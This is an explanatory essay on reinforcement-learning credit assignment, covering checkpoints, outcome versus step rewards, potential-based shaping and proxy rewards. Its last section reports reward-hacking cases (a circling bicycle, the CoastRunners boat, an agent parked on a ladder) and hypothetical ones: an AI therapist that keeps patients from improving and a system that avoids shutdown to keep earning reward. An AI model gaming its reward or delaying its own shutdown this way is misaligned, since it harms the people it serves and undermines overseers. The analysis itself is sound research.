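A checkpoint is a judgement of the work partway through. The effect of a step then has to be detectable only at the next checkpoint, so the hardest step to judge is the first in the longest stretch without a checkpoint. If every step blurs the effects of earlier steps equally, even spacing is best. Emadi compared four ways of placing three checkpoints in a 20-step process. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and between 0.69 and 0.77 with the others.

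When η = 0.85, detecting a fault that occurs 50 steps before the final test, with a combined error rate of 10%, takes at least 13,700 wafers. Adding an inspection at the midpoint reduces this minimum to about 235. In Emadi's example, each final test costs $10 and each inspection costs $50, so the minimum total cost falls from about $137,000 to $14,000.

If steps blur the signal unequally, the best method is to greedily place each checkpoint as late as the available data allow, then repeat from there. Emadi applies this to a customer who has 50 contacts with a company, where η is 0.6 for the first eleven and 0.95 afterwards. With data on 1,000 customers, a single checkpoint after 16 contacts is enough. In general, though, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the amount of data manageable.

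How far this result applies to a real agent depends on the retention rate η, which Emadi did not measure for a language model. The experiments that confirmed the decay used artificial chains built to have a known η. In one worked example, a reasoning model has a critical horizon of 32 steps with a million samples, but the probabilities are invented. When each state leads with certainty to its own distinct successor, η is 1 and the signal does not fade.

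The fading also depends on the agent's own behaviour. In the corridor, if the agent chooses each direction by coin toss, a correct first step raises its chance of reaching the reward of 20 from zero to 1 in 16. If the agent instead goes right 90% of the time in later states, the same step raises the chance to 66%, and if it always goes right in them, to 100%. Learning the end of a task first therefore makes the beginning easier to learn.

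### When the final reward is enough

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an agent passes through twenty rooms in a row, each with two doors. Both doors lead to the next room, but only one gives a point. The agent chooses doors at random and sees only its total at the end. Like the delayed totals that Laidlaw and colleagues considered, this single reward still shows which actions help. For each room, the agent compares its average total when it took the left door with its average total when it took the right. With 200 random attempts, this identifies all twenty correct doors about 99% of the time.

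*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this. Its method takes recorded attempts, each with only a total reward, and finds the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals. It then passes these step rewards to any algorithm that learns from them. The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the horizon rather than exponentially.

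Jia and colleagues show why such estimates are rarely badly wrong, even though an overestimate at one step can hide an underestimate at another. Many attempts pass through the same state by different routes and leave it in different ways, and what happens after that state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. If the error up to that point varied widely between attempts, the later errors could not cancel it every time, and the totals would fit badly. A good fit therefore means that, at every state the agent visits often, the accumulated error is roughly the same across attempts.

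Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many more recorded attempts are needed when only total rewards are available. The number grows by an extra factor of the horizon, so a 50-step task needs on the order of 50 times as many attempts as it would with step rewards. They proved that no algorithm can avoid this. For written chains of reasoning, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, puts the advantage of supervising each step at n/log n for n steps, or nearly sevenfold for twenty steps. A designer might well accept these substantial disadvantages to avoid judging every step by hand.

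### What coverage means

The theorem of Jia and colleagues requires the data to cover good behaviour. They measure this coverage with a coefficient C. For every action in every state, they divide how often the policy of interest takes it by how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to C.

In the twenty rooms, the best policy always uses the correct door and random behaviour uses it half the time, so C is 2. The data only have to include each good choice somewhere, not a complete perfect attempt, which random behaviour produces about once in a million tries. In the twenty-step corridor, the best policy always reaches the last state and goes right there, while random behaviour does so about once in a million attempts. C is therefore about a million, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

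Language models are closer to the corridor in this respect. Jia and colleagues point out that when a model adds one token at a time, its last state contains the whole text. Covering each choice therefore means covering whole attempts. A policy that reproduces only a model's successes has a C of 10 if the model solves the problem in one attempt out of ten, and a C of a million if it succeeds once in a million attempts. In practice, coverage means that good attempts, or good pieces of attempts that the learner can recombine, already occur in the data at a reasonable rate. Demonstrations and pretraining can both provide them.

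Good coverage is not enough if the final result reveals too little about the individual choices. Suppose the learner gets one point for choosing the correct door in all twenty rooms and nothing otherwise. C is still 2, but nearly every random attempt scores zero, so comparing averages reveals nothing. Ren and Xie proved that when every step must succeed, a learner may need about 2^H recorded attempts, even with good coverage and no chance events. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues does not apply because the outcome is no longer a sum of rewards that depend only on the room and the door. We could make the outcome such a sum by recording in each state whether every door so far was correct. But random behaviour would almost never reach the last room without a mistake, so C would rise to about a million.

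Giving a point for each correct door makes this task learnable again, but it also changes the agent's goal from getting every door right to getting as many right as possible. Emadi gives the example of a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 steps are correct, but the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time. Emadi proposes training on the sum of the points at first, then shifting the weight towards complete correctness as the agent improves.

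Agents that collect their own data face similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that explores by acting on the most optimistic estimate consistent with its results. It needs only polynomially many attempts if a single mixture of data could cover every policy under consideration. But the paper also shows that even a short task can need step rewards. In a two-step task constructed for the paper, where the reward depends on d features, learning takes about d² attempts from step rewards but exponentially many in d from outcomes.

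### Why the two results are compatible

Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage, arguing that their guarantee no longer helps when any step may fail, because C then grows exponentially with the length of the process. This explains the corridor but not every case. If each stage has a 4% chance of flipping good to bad or bad to good, both conditions remain common at every stage and coverage is good, but Emadi's bound still applies because it concerns a different question.

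The bound concerns detecting an early difference from final results alone. An agent trying to get a high return can often ignore a difference this hard to detect. Over 50 stages, each with a 4% chance of switching between good and bad, starting good instead of bad raises the chance of a good final result by only 1.5 percentage points. If the later stages became more reliable, the early difference would matter more, but it would also be easier to detect.

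A learner can also use what it sees along the way. If it can tell after each stage whether the wafer is good or bad, it can measure how often each stage changes the wafer's condition and combine these measurements, without tracing any fault to the end. The Bellman equation lets an agent do the same in the corridor. Once S4 has a value, the agent can judge a move from S3 one step later. Emadi's limit applies fully when the learner sees everything but can't recognise what is good, as when a student reads every line of a half-finished proof without knowing whether its approach will work.

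### What the argument establishes

A pass-or-fail result never carries more than one bit of information, and an agent that can learn only from reward learns nothing until it finds some. These limits alone don't determine how many attempts a task takes. The exponential figures come from the worst case, in which the agent starts with no useful habits and either explores at random or rarely visits the same state twice. Early steps become exponentially hard to judge only when later steps obscure their effects and the agent learns only from final results.

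The argument supports the claim that an agent needs information between the start and the finish. The designer can supply this information through rewards, but the agent may also get it from the states it observes, from earlier training or from its own value estimates. Some agents learn to reach a goal without any reward.

An agent can produce step rewards from outcomes. Jia and colleagues analyse a method that starts attempts from a chosen state with different first actions and lets a fixed policy finish them. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value under that policy. The researchers proved that training on exact advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as training on the original reward, whichever fixed policy finishes the attempts. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the coin-tosser's advantage for going right at S0 is −0.96, but the discounted advantages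 along the whole route add up to 9.64, compared with 0.96 for going left. The agent must therefore add up the advantages rather than take the largest at each step. Q-values are not a safe substitute because each already includes later rewards, so adding them up counts those rewards several times.

A model trained only on outcomes can also develop information about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If the verdicts become accurate, and the outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct, then the written reasoning must contain information about the steps. This guarantee weakens if the verdicts remain inaccurate or the outcome depends only loosely on the steps, so it helps least when a model rarely succeeds.

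The case for rewards from the designer is strongest when these other sources all fail at once: good attempts are too rare to learn from, states hardly ever repeat, and the agent can't tell a promising half-finished attempt from a hopeless one. A weak prover working on a long proof may be in this position. Someone then has to judge the intermediate steps or give the prover easier problems first.

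## Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

A designer can turn judgements about intermediate steps into extra rewards, a practice called shaping. The danger is that the agent may come to prefer the extra rewards to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

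F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward by moving to a more promising state and loses it by moving back, so it can't accumulate extra reward by going round in circles.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_N. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

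The potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, leaving γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The extra rewards then change the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

The argument also works from any later state. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 result, that the same shift applies to the values of any policy. A nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal.

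In the corridor with γ = 0.9, let the potential of state Sk be 4k, so it rises by 4 with each step to the right. The table shows each action's shaped reward, first with this potential and then with the true optimal values as the potential.

| State | Right, Φ = 4k | Left, Φ = 4k | Right, Φ = true value | Left, Φ = true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | −8.68 |
| S1 | 2.2 | −4 | 0 | −11.87 |
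| S2 | 1.8 | −8 | 0 | −14.3 |
| S3 | 1.4 | −12 | 0 | −17 |
| S4 | 4 | −16 | 0 | −20 |

With Φ = 4k, going right at the start gives −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, compared with 1 for going left. The better action now has the higher immediate reward in all five states, whereas before shaping this was true only at S4. The extra rewards along the walk are 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.4 and −16, which add up to zero after discounting, so the whole walk is still worth 9.68. An agent that goes right once and then turns back gets 2.6 followed by −4, which is worth −1 after discounting, the same as without shaping.

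With the true values as the potential, every step to the right scores 0 and every step to the left scores below 0. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that, in every task, the shaped reward for an action equals its advantage under the best policy, on average if chance is involved. This advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so an agent that simply takes the largest immediate reward will behave optimally.

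Shaping doesn't change the preferences of an agent that discounts steeply. With γ = 0.5 in both the task and the formula, the extra rewards cancel again, and taking the reward of 1 remains the best choice.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. In the corridor, giving the left exit at S0 a potential of 10 would raise the return for going left from 1 to 10, which is more than the 9.68 for walking.

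Leaving out the extra reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then keeps the extra rewards it collected earlier. In the corridor, walking to S4 and turning back would be worth 7.06 instead of −3.44, which is more than taking the reward of 1 would be worth. When a time limit stops an attempt in an ordinary state, that state also needs a potential of zero for that attempt, although it can keep its usual potential in others.

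Ng and his colleagues also showed that no other formula is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer makes assumptions about the task's rewards and about where actions lead, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. However, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial task has some extra rewards that preserve the best policy but cannot be derived from a potential.

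For example, raising the final reward in the corridor from 20 to 21 doesn't change the best policy. No potential-based reward can make only this change, because one that added 1 to going right at S4 would also add 1 to going left there. But if the final reward were 6, walking would be worth 0.50, and the agent should take the reward of 1 instead. Raising the final reward to 7 would make walking worth 1.15 and change the best first move. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the final reward is before adding to it, whereas potential-based rewards don't change the best policy, whatever the size of the final reward.

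### Learned values as a dense signal

The true values make an ideal potential, but an agent that already had them would have nothing left to learn. Temporal-difference learning lets an agent build up estimates of them as it acts. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate for the action with the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error. In Q-learning, a common version of the method, it is

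δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent then adds α · δ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the attempt.

Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at 0, α is 1, and the agent is made to walk to the end five times. After each pass, its estimates for going right are as shown in the table.

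| After pass | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 20 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 14.3 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | −1 | 11.87 | 14.3 | 17 | 20 |
| 5 | 9.68 | 11.87 | 14.3 | 17 | 20 |

On the first pass, the agent learns about the reward of 20 only at S4. On the second, the step from S3 leads to S4, which the agent now values at 20, so its estimate at S3 rises to 17. The effect of the reward moves back one state per pass and reaches the start on the fifth. This would take longer with a smaller learning rate.

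Later passes don't need to reach the end. A coin-tosser needs 32 attempts on average to find the 20. After that, it only has to get from S3 to S4 once more to learn the value of S3, which takes another 16 attempts on average. The remaining states take 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 62 attempts, whereas five complete walks would take 160.

The temporal-difference error has the same form as a shaped reward. If V(s) is the agent's estimate of the value of the best action in s, the error after taking that action is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward the agent would receive if a designer used V as the potential. An agent that learns values therefore makes its own dense signal, even when the task gives a reward only at the end. Once the estimates are right, a mistake produces a negative signal immediately.

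But the agent must still find the reward first. In a twenty-step corridor, an agent that chose each move by coin toss would need about 2.1 million attempts to learn the value of the first step, half of them before its first success. Even in the short corridor, the estimate for going right at S0 stays at −1 for the first four passes, so an agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would not get beyond the first pass.

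### Does shaping add anything?

Potential-based shaping may seem to be a roundabout way of giving an agent better initial guesses. For Q-learning this is literally true, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved. Compare an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). For the same step, their errors are

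shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

unshaped: r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′ and can be taken outside the maximum. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount after every step, and their estimates for state s always differ by Φ(s). Nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state, so the two agents also behave alike. In the corridor, shaping with Φ = 4k has the same effect as starting with estimates of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

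Shaping is still useful because initial estimates matter a great deal. With Φ = 4k, a single step to the right raises the estimate for walking above 1, while the unshaped agent needed five complete passes. But the agent still has to try that first step. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the true values can make the search for a goal exponentially long. In tasks without chance events, estimates that are too high keep the search polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions until the results lower its estimates. A potential can therefore make the best policy much harder to find without changing it.

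Wiewiora recommended setting the initial estimates directly when the agent stores its values in a table. This is difficult with a neural network because a designer can't just write in a value for each state, so shaping may be more practical. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training, although the best policy stays the same. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that certain forms of shaping speed up learning for agents that learn a model of the task and plan with it.

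A similar objection applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The simplest update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from that return whichever action was taken, so the subtraction has no effect on the average update.

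We can check this at S4, where an agent that chooses its direction by tossing a coin gets a return of 20 for going right and 0 for going left. The usual update multiplies the return by ½ after going right and by −½ after going left. A positive result makes going right more likely.

| Potential of S4 | Update after going right | Update after going left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
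| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | −40 | 50 | 5 |

The average is always 5. A potential of 100 makes the updates vary widely, but a potential of 10, the value of S4 for this agent, removes the noise. Shaping can therefore reduce noise in a policy-gradient method, and so can the agent's own value estimates.

The proof covers updates that use all the later rewards in an attempt, but an agent that considers only the next few will be affected by the difference between 2.6 and 1 at the start of the corridor. Gupta and colleagues developed a method that favours this kind of immediate guidance and doesn't require a potential. It learns how much weight to give a designer's extra rewards by checking whether the resulting policy does well on the original reward, and it can reduce the weight of misleading rewards to zero.

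### Where a good potential comes from

Rough knowledge of the task is sometimes enough to write a good potential, which partly answers the remaining objection that the designer must already know a lot. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 experiments in which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Every step had a reward of −1. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the rewards still to come. In another version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag.

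Other knowledge, such as the advice to "go right or down", is harder to express as a potential. An earlier method turned such advice into a potential while the agent was learning. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that this method could change the best policy after all, and that correcting the error removed the gain in learning speed. They instead bias the agent's choices towards the advice at first, then gradually reduce the bias to zero.

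That method and two potential-based ones did poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Forbes and colleagues used them to convert a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, into a form that preserves the best policy, but none did better than the unconverted bonus. One of the potential-based methods lets the agent collect the bonus throughout an attempt and takes it all back on the last step, which may be long after the actions that earned it. A conversion can preserve the best policy but remove the guidance the agent needs to find it. The team got better results with a method that changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best.

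An agent can also learn a potential from other tasks. Zou and colleagues trained a network on a family of related tasks, such as different mazes, so that its value estimates could adapt quickly to a new task. They then used those estimates as the potential in the new task. This replaces the designer's knowledge with experience, but the agent needs related tasks that it can already learn.

### Scaling and shifting the potential

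Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the true values as the potential in a grid of 25 × 25 squares. When all estimates started at −1 or at 1, the agent did not settle on the best route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to become stable. Correct moves had a shaped reward of zero, so estimates of 1 were too high and the agent had to try every action, possibly many times. Estimates of −1 were too low, so any action it tried looked better than the rest, even a wrong one.

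More generally, a step raises the agent's initial estimate Q₀ only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. If the potential in the corridor is k instead of 4k, the first step to the right has a shaped reward of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so an agent whose estimates start at zero lowers its estimate for a correct move.

Müller and Kudenko correct this by shifting the potential of every state except the final ones. In the corridor, subtracting 10 adds 1 to the reward for every step that doesn't end the attempt, so the first step to the right now scores 0.9. But going left at S0 scores 11, because the agent moves from a potential of −10 to 0. Walking is still the best policy, with a Q-value of 19.68 at the start, but an agent that has just begun learning will favour the exit.

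The same trade-off appeared in their experiments. In a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tested initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the shift their formula recommended led to the best route within 250,000 steps. When every step had a reward of −1, the agent using the recommended shift learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an attempt.

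The shift also helped a neural network in Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Every step had a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts tested, only those that added 0 or 1 to each step let the network solve the task reliably. Adding 1, which cancels the penalty, worked best.

The potential also mustn't be too large. With Φ = 6k in the corridor, S4 has a potential of 24, so the step that earns the reward of 20 gives a total of −4. The best policy stays the same, but the agent is penalised the first time it reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping potentials below the reward for the goal when estimates start at zero.

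A step towards the goal can also earn a negative extra reward if it raises the potential too little. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is positive, the extra reward is positive only when the potential rises by more than a ninth of its current value. In a longer corridor with Φ = 4k, every step towards the goal after S9 would therefore earn a negative extra reward. A potential that grows exponentially avoids this if each step raises it by more than a ninth.

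### Potentials from images

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) replaces the designer with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives a short description of the goal and two images of a simulated robot arm at work, and picks the image that shows more progress. A smaller network learns from these choices to give each image a score, which serves as the potential. The potential is always below 0.9, because the reward for the goal is 1, and it is zero at the end of an attempt.

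The tests covered seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, and used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The models chose the right image between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. In the four simpler tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

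Even with such poor judgements, agents learned faster than they did from the reward for the goal alone. On the button-pressing task, where the labels were 59.4% accurate, the method also beat a hand-designed dense reward. On the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, the improvement was slight. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, without the potential formula, worked about as well in two of the five tasks in the main comparison. It interfered with learning in the other three, where errors in the labels could lead the agent to a worse policy.

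To test how much label accuracy mattered, the team replaced the model's labels on the door task with artificial ones and ran each setting 20 times. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, the agent still learned the task, and although it started out worse than the unshaped agent, it eventually did better. Wrong labels can't have guided it towards the door, so some of the benefit probably came from extra exploration. The gains in the main experiments, which used only five runs per setting, may therefore overstate how much the agents learned from the model's judgements.

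## When a means is rewarded as if it were the end

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because an agent that retreats loses the reward it gained by advancing. Most rewards for progress lack this safeguard. The designer rewards an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means, and hopes the agent will go on to the terminal goal, which matters for its own sake. If the agent can collect the instrumental reward repeatedly, it may get more total reward by never reaching the terminal goal.

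### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough to teach balance. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) reports that the agent needed about 500 falls on average to learn it. For the ride, they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles, which earned reward indefinitely without completing the task. Unless the goal is at the exact centre of the circle, a circling bicycle gets closer to it for half of each lap and further away for the other half. Circling therefore earns reward overall whenever approaching the goal adds more reward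 than moving away subtracts. About twenty years later, researchers with newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and reach its target without any shaping.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it turned in a wide circle, timed to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

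DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not derived from a potential function. That describes the effect fairly, but nobody had added the targets to help the agent learn. They were the game's own scoring system, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. A designer can therefore reward a means by accident when adopting an existing measure.

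In the third case, Ibarz and others (2018) trained an agent to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. A network had learned the agent's reward function from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues explain that it could return to the top rung repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward. Their evidence is a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder. This suggests that the learned reward for climbing reflected what climbing leads to, though one video can't rule out other faults in the learned reward.

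The original corridor doesn't have this problem, because going left ends the attempt and the agent can pass through each state only once. Suppose we let the agent wait in S3 and, to encourage it to get that far, give it a reward of 2 for every step it spends there. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while going on is worth 17, so the agent walks to S3 and never leaves. Under the original rewards, this earns it −2.71, less than the 1 it could have taken at the start. A single reward for first reaching S3 would not have this effect, since waiting would earn nothing more.

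### How a small error leads to the worst outcome

The waiting bonus in this example is fairly large. Marklund and colleagues devised a task in which a very small error is enough. It has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and moves to the instrumental goal.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
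- The terminal goal has a reward of M and sends the agent back to the common state.

The task never ends, so the measure of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst possible is −1, which the agent gets by moving to the instrumental goal and staying there.

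Suppose that training uses a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true one, which differs only in giving 5 at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while an agent that goes on earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its average true reward is −1 per step. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect. The terminal goal gives far more per visit, but the agent can visit it only once every 102 steps, whereas it can collect the reward at the instrumental goal on every step.

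Designers and human judges are unlikely to pick such a payment at random. They pay for the instrumental goal because it has high value. To define this error exactly, Marklund and colleagues use relative value, which adds up how far the expected later rewards lie above or below the long-run average. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal is worth 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The two are nearly equal because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step away from the 100. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward with value if

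c · r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V(s)

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Here r is the true reward and V the relative value under the best policy. The constants c, which must be positive, and k allow for a change of scale or a fixed amount added to every reward, neither of which affects which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1 the agent receives the value of each state as if it were a reward.

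| Degree of conflation β | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy average for going on | Proxy average for staying | True average of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 8.81 | 1.07 | 8.81 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

When the share of true reward in the proxy drops from 98% to 97%, the agent switches from the right policy to the worst possible one. The switch is abrupt, so the designer doesn't see behaviour gradually worsen as a warning.

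Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any degree of conflation, however small. Every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3. For β = 0.03, that means an M above 10,000 and an ε below 0.01. The proof needs these limits, but the same failure can occur with a smaller M, as the table shows for M = 100.

The result depends on the low probability of leaving the common state. If the agent could always leave at once, a round trip would take three steps and average 33. Even with β = 1, going on would earn slightly more than staying (33.3 against 33), so no degree of conflation would change the best policy.

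The team uses this example to identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. The task has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. The ladder example meets both conditions because completing the level ends the game, while the top rung is always available.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, it gets the most reward by never asking for more than one minute. In another of their examples, designers want a system to shut down. If the system is rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it has a reason to keep running so that it can take more of them.

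These two cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more general, but they leave a broader theorem to future work. They also concede that a real proxy is unlikely to be the exact mixture of reward and value that their definition requires.

### How human choices produce the error

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is difficult. In the usual method, which Christiano and others popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that the person picks the first clip with probability

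σ(R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards within the clips, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. It then finds the rewards that best explain the recorded choices.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot in a grid that has treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. People choose between two clips of the robot, and a formula predicts their choices from the total reward in each clip. If neither clip reaches the treasure, both totals are zero, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But most people would choose the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure. A method that uses this formula to infer reward from people's choices can fit that preference only by wrongly assigning reward to squares along the way.

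Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens if people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. They assume unlimited data, with each choice comparing two single steps from the same state and the comparisons connecting all the states. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state task, an agent trained on this reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is 1.01 for ε = 0.01. A round trip is worth making only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every version of the task worth doing. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which we have seen can be just as bad.

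The fault lies in the assumption about how people choose, so one remedy is to change it. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed adding the value of the last state to the formula and learning both reward and value from the choices. In the treasure grid, the value function could then explain why people prefer to see the robot approach the treasure, and the reward for those squares could remain zero. Marklund and colleagues still doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly, and the table shows that the three-state task allows little error.

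People may also score an action by how good it is compared with the best one available, as they often did in experiments by Ho and others that Marklund and colleagues cite. Such a score is close to the action's advantage, which does much less harm than value when used as a reward. In the three-state task, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.97 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent rewarded with advantages has no reason to stay. But Knox and others (2024) found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the exact advantages. For example, the best action should score exactly zero, because if a trainer gives every good action a positive score, an agent may be able to keep earning reward by repeating a loop of actions.

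### When a designer should reward a means

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal. If subgoals earned reward, it warns, "the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal." In chess, a program that follows this advice gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Van Roy points out that a player cares about protecting the queen only to the extent that it helps to win.

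Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead separate the designer's objective, which is used to judge how well an agent has done, from the reward, which the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads a particular learner to do best on the designer's objective, and for a limited learner it may not be the objective itself. For example, natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal can't learn what to eat from how many descendants it leaves, because that result comes far too late. Evolution has made eating, a means to reproduction, rewarding in itself from birth, so an animal can learn where to find food within a day.

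The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the designer cares about the undiscounted total, but can only build agents with γ = 0.5. Such an agent takes the reward of 1 if it is trained on the designer's objective. A one-off bonus of 2 for the first step to the right raises the Q-value of that step from −0.63 to 1.38, so the agent walks to the end, which gives the designer a total of 16. The designer adds the bonus only to make up for the agent's short horizon, and doesn't value the first step for its own sake.

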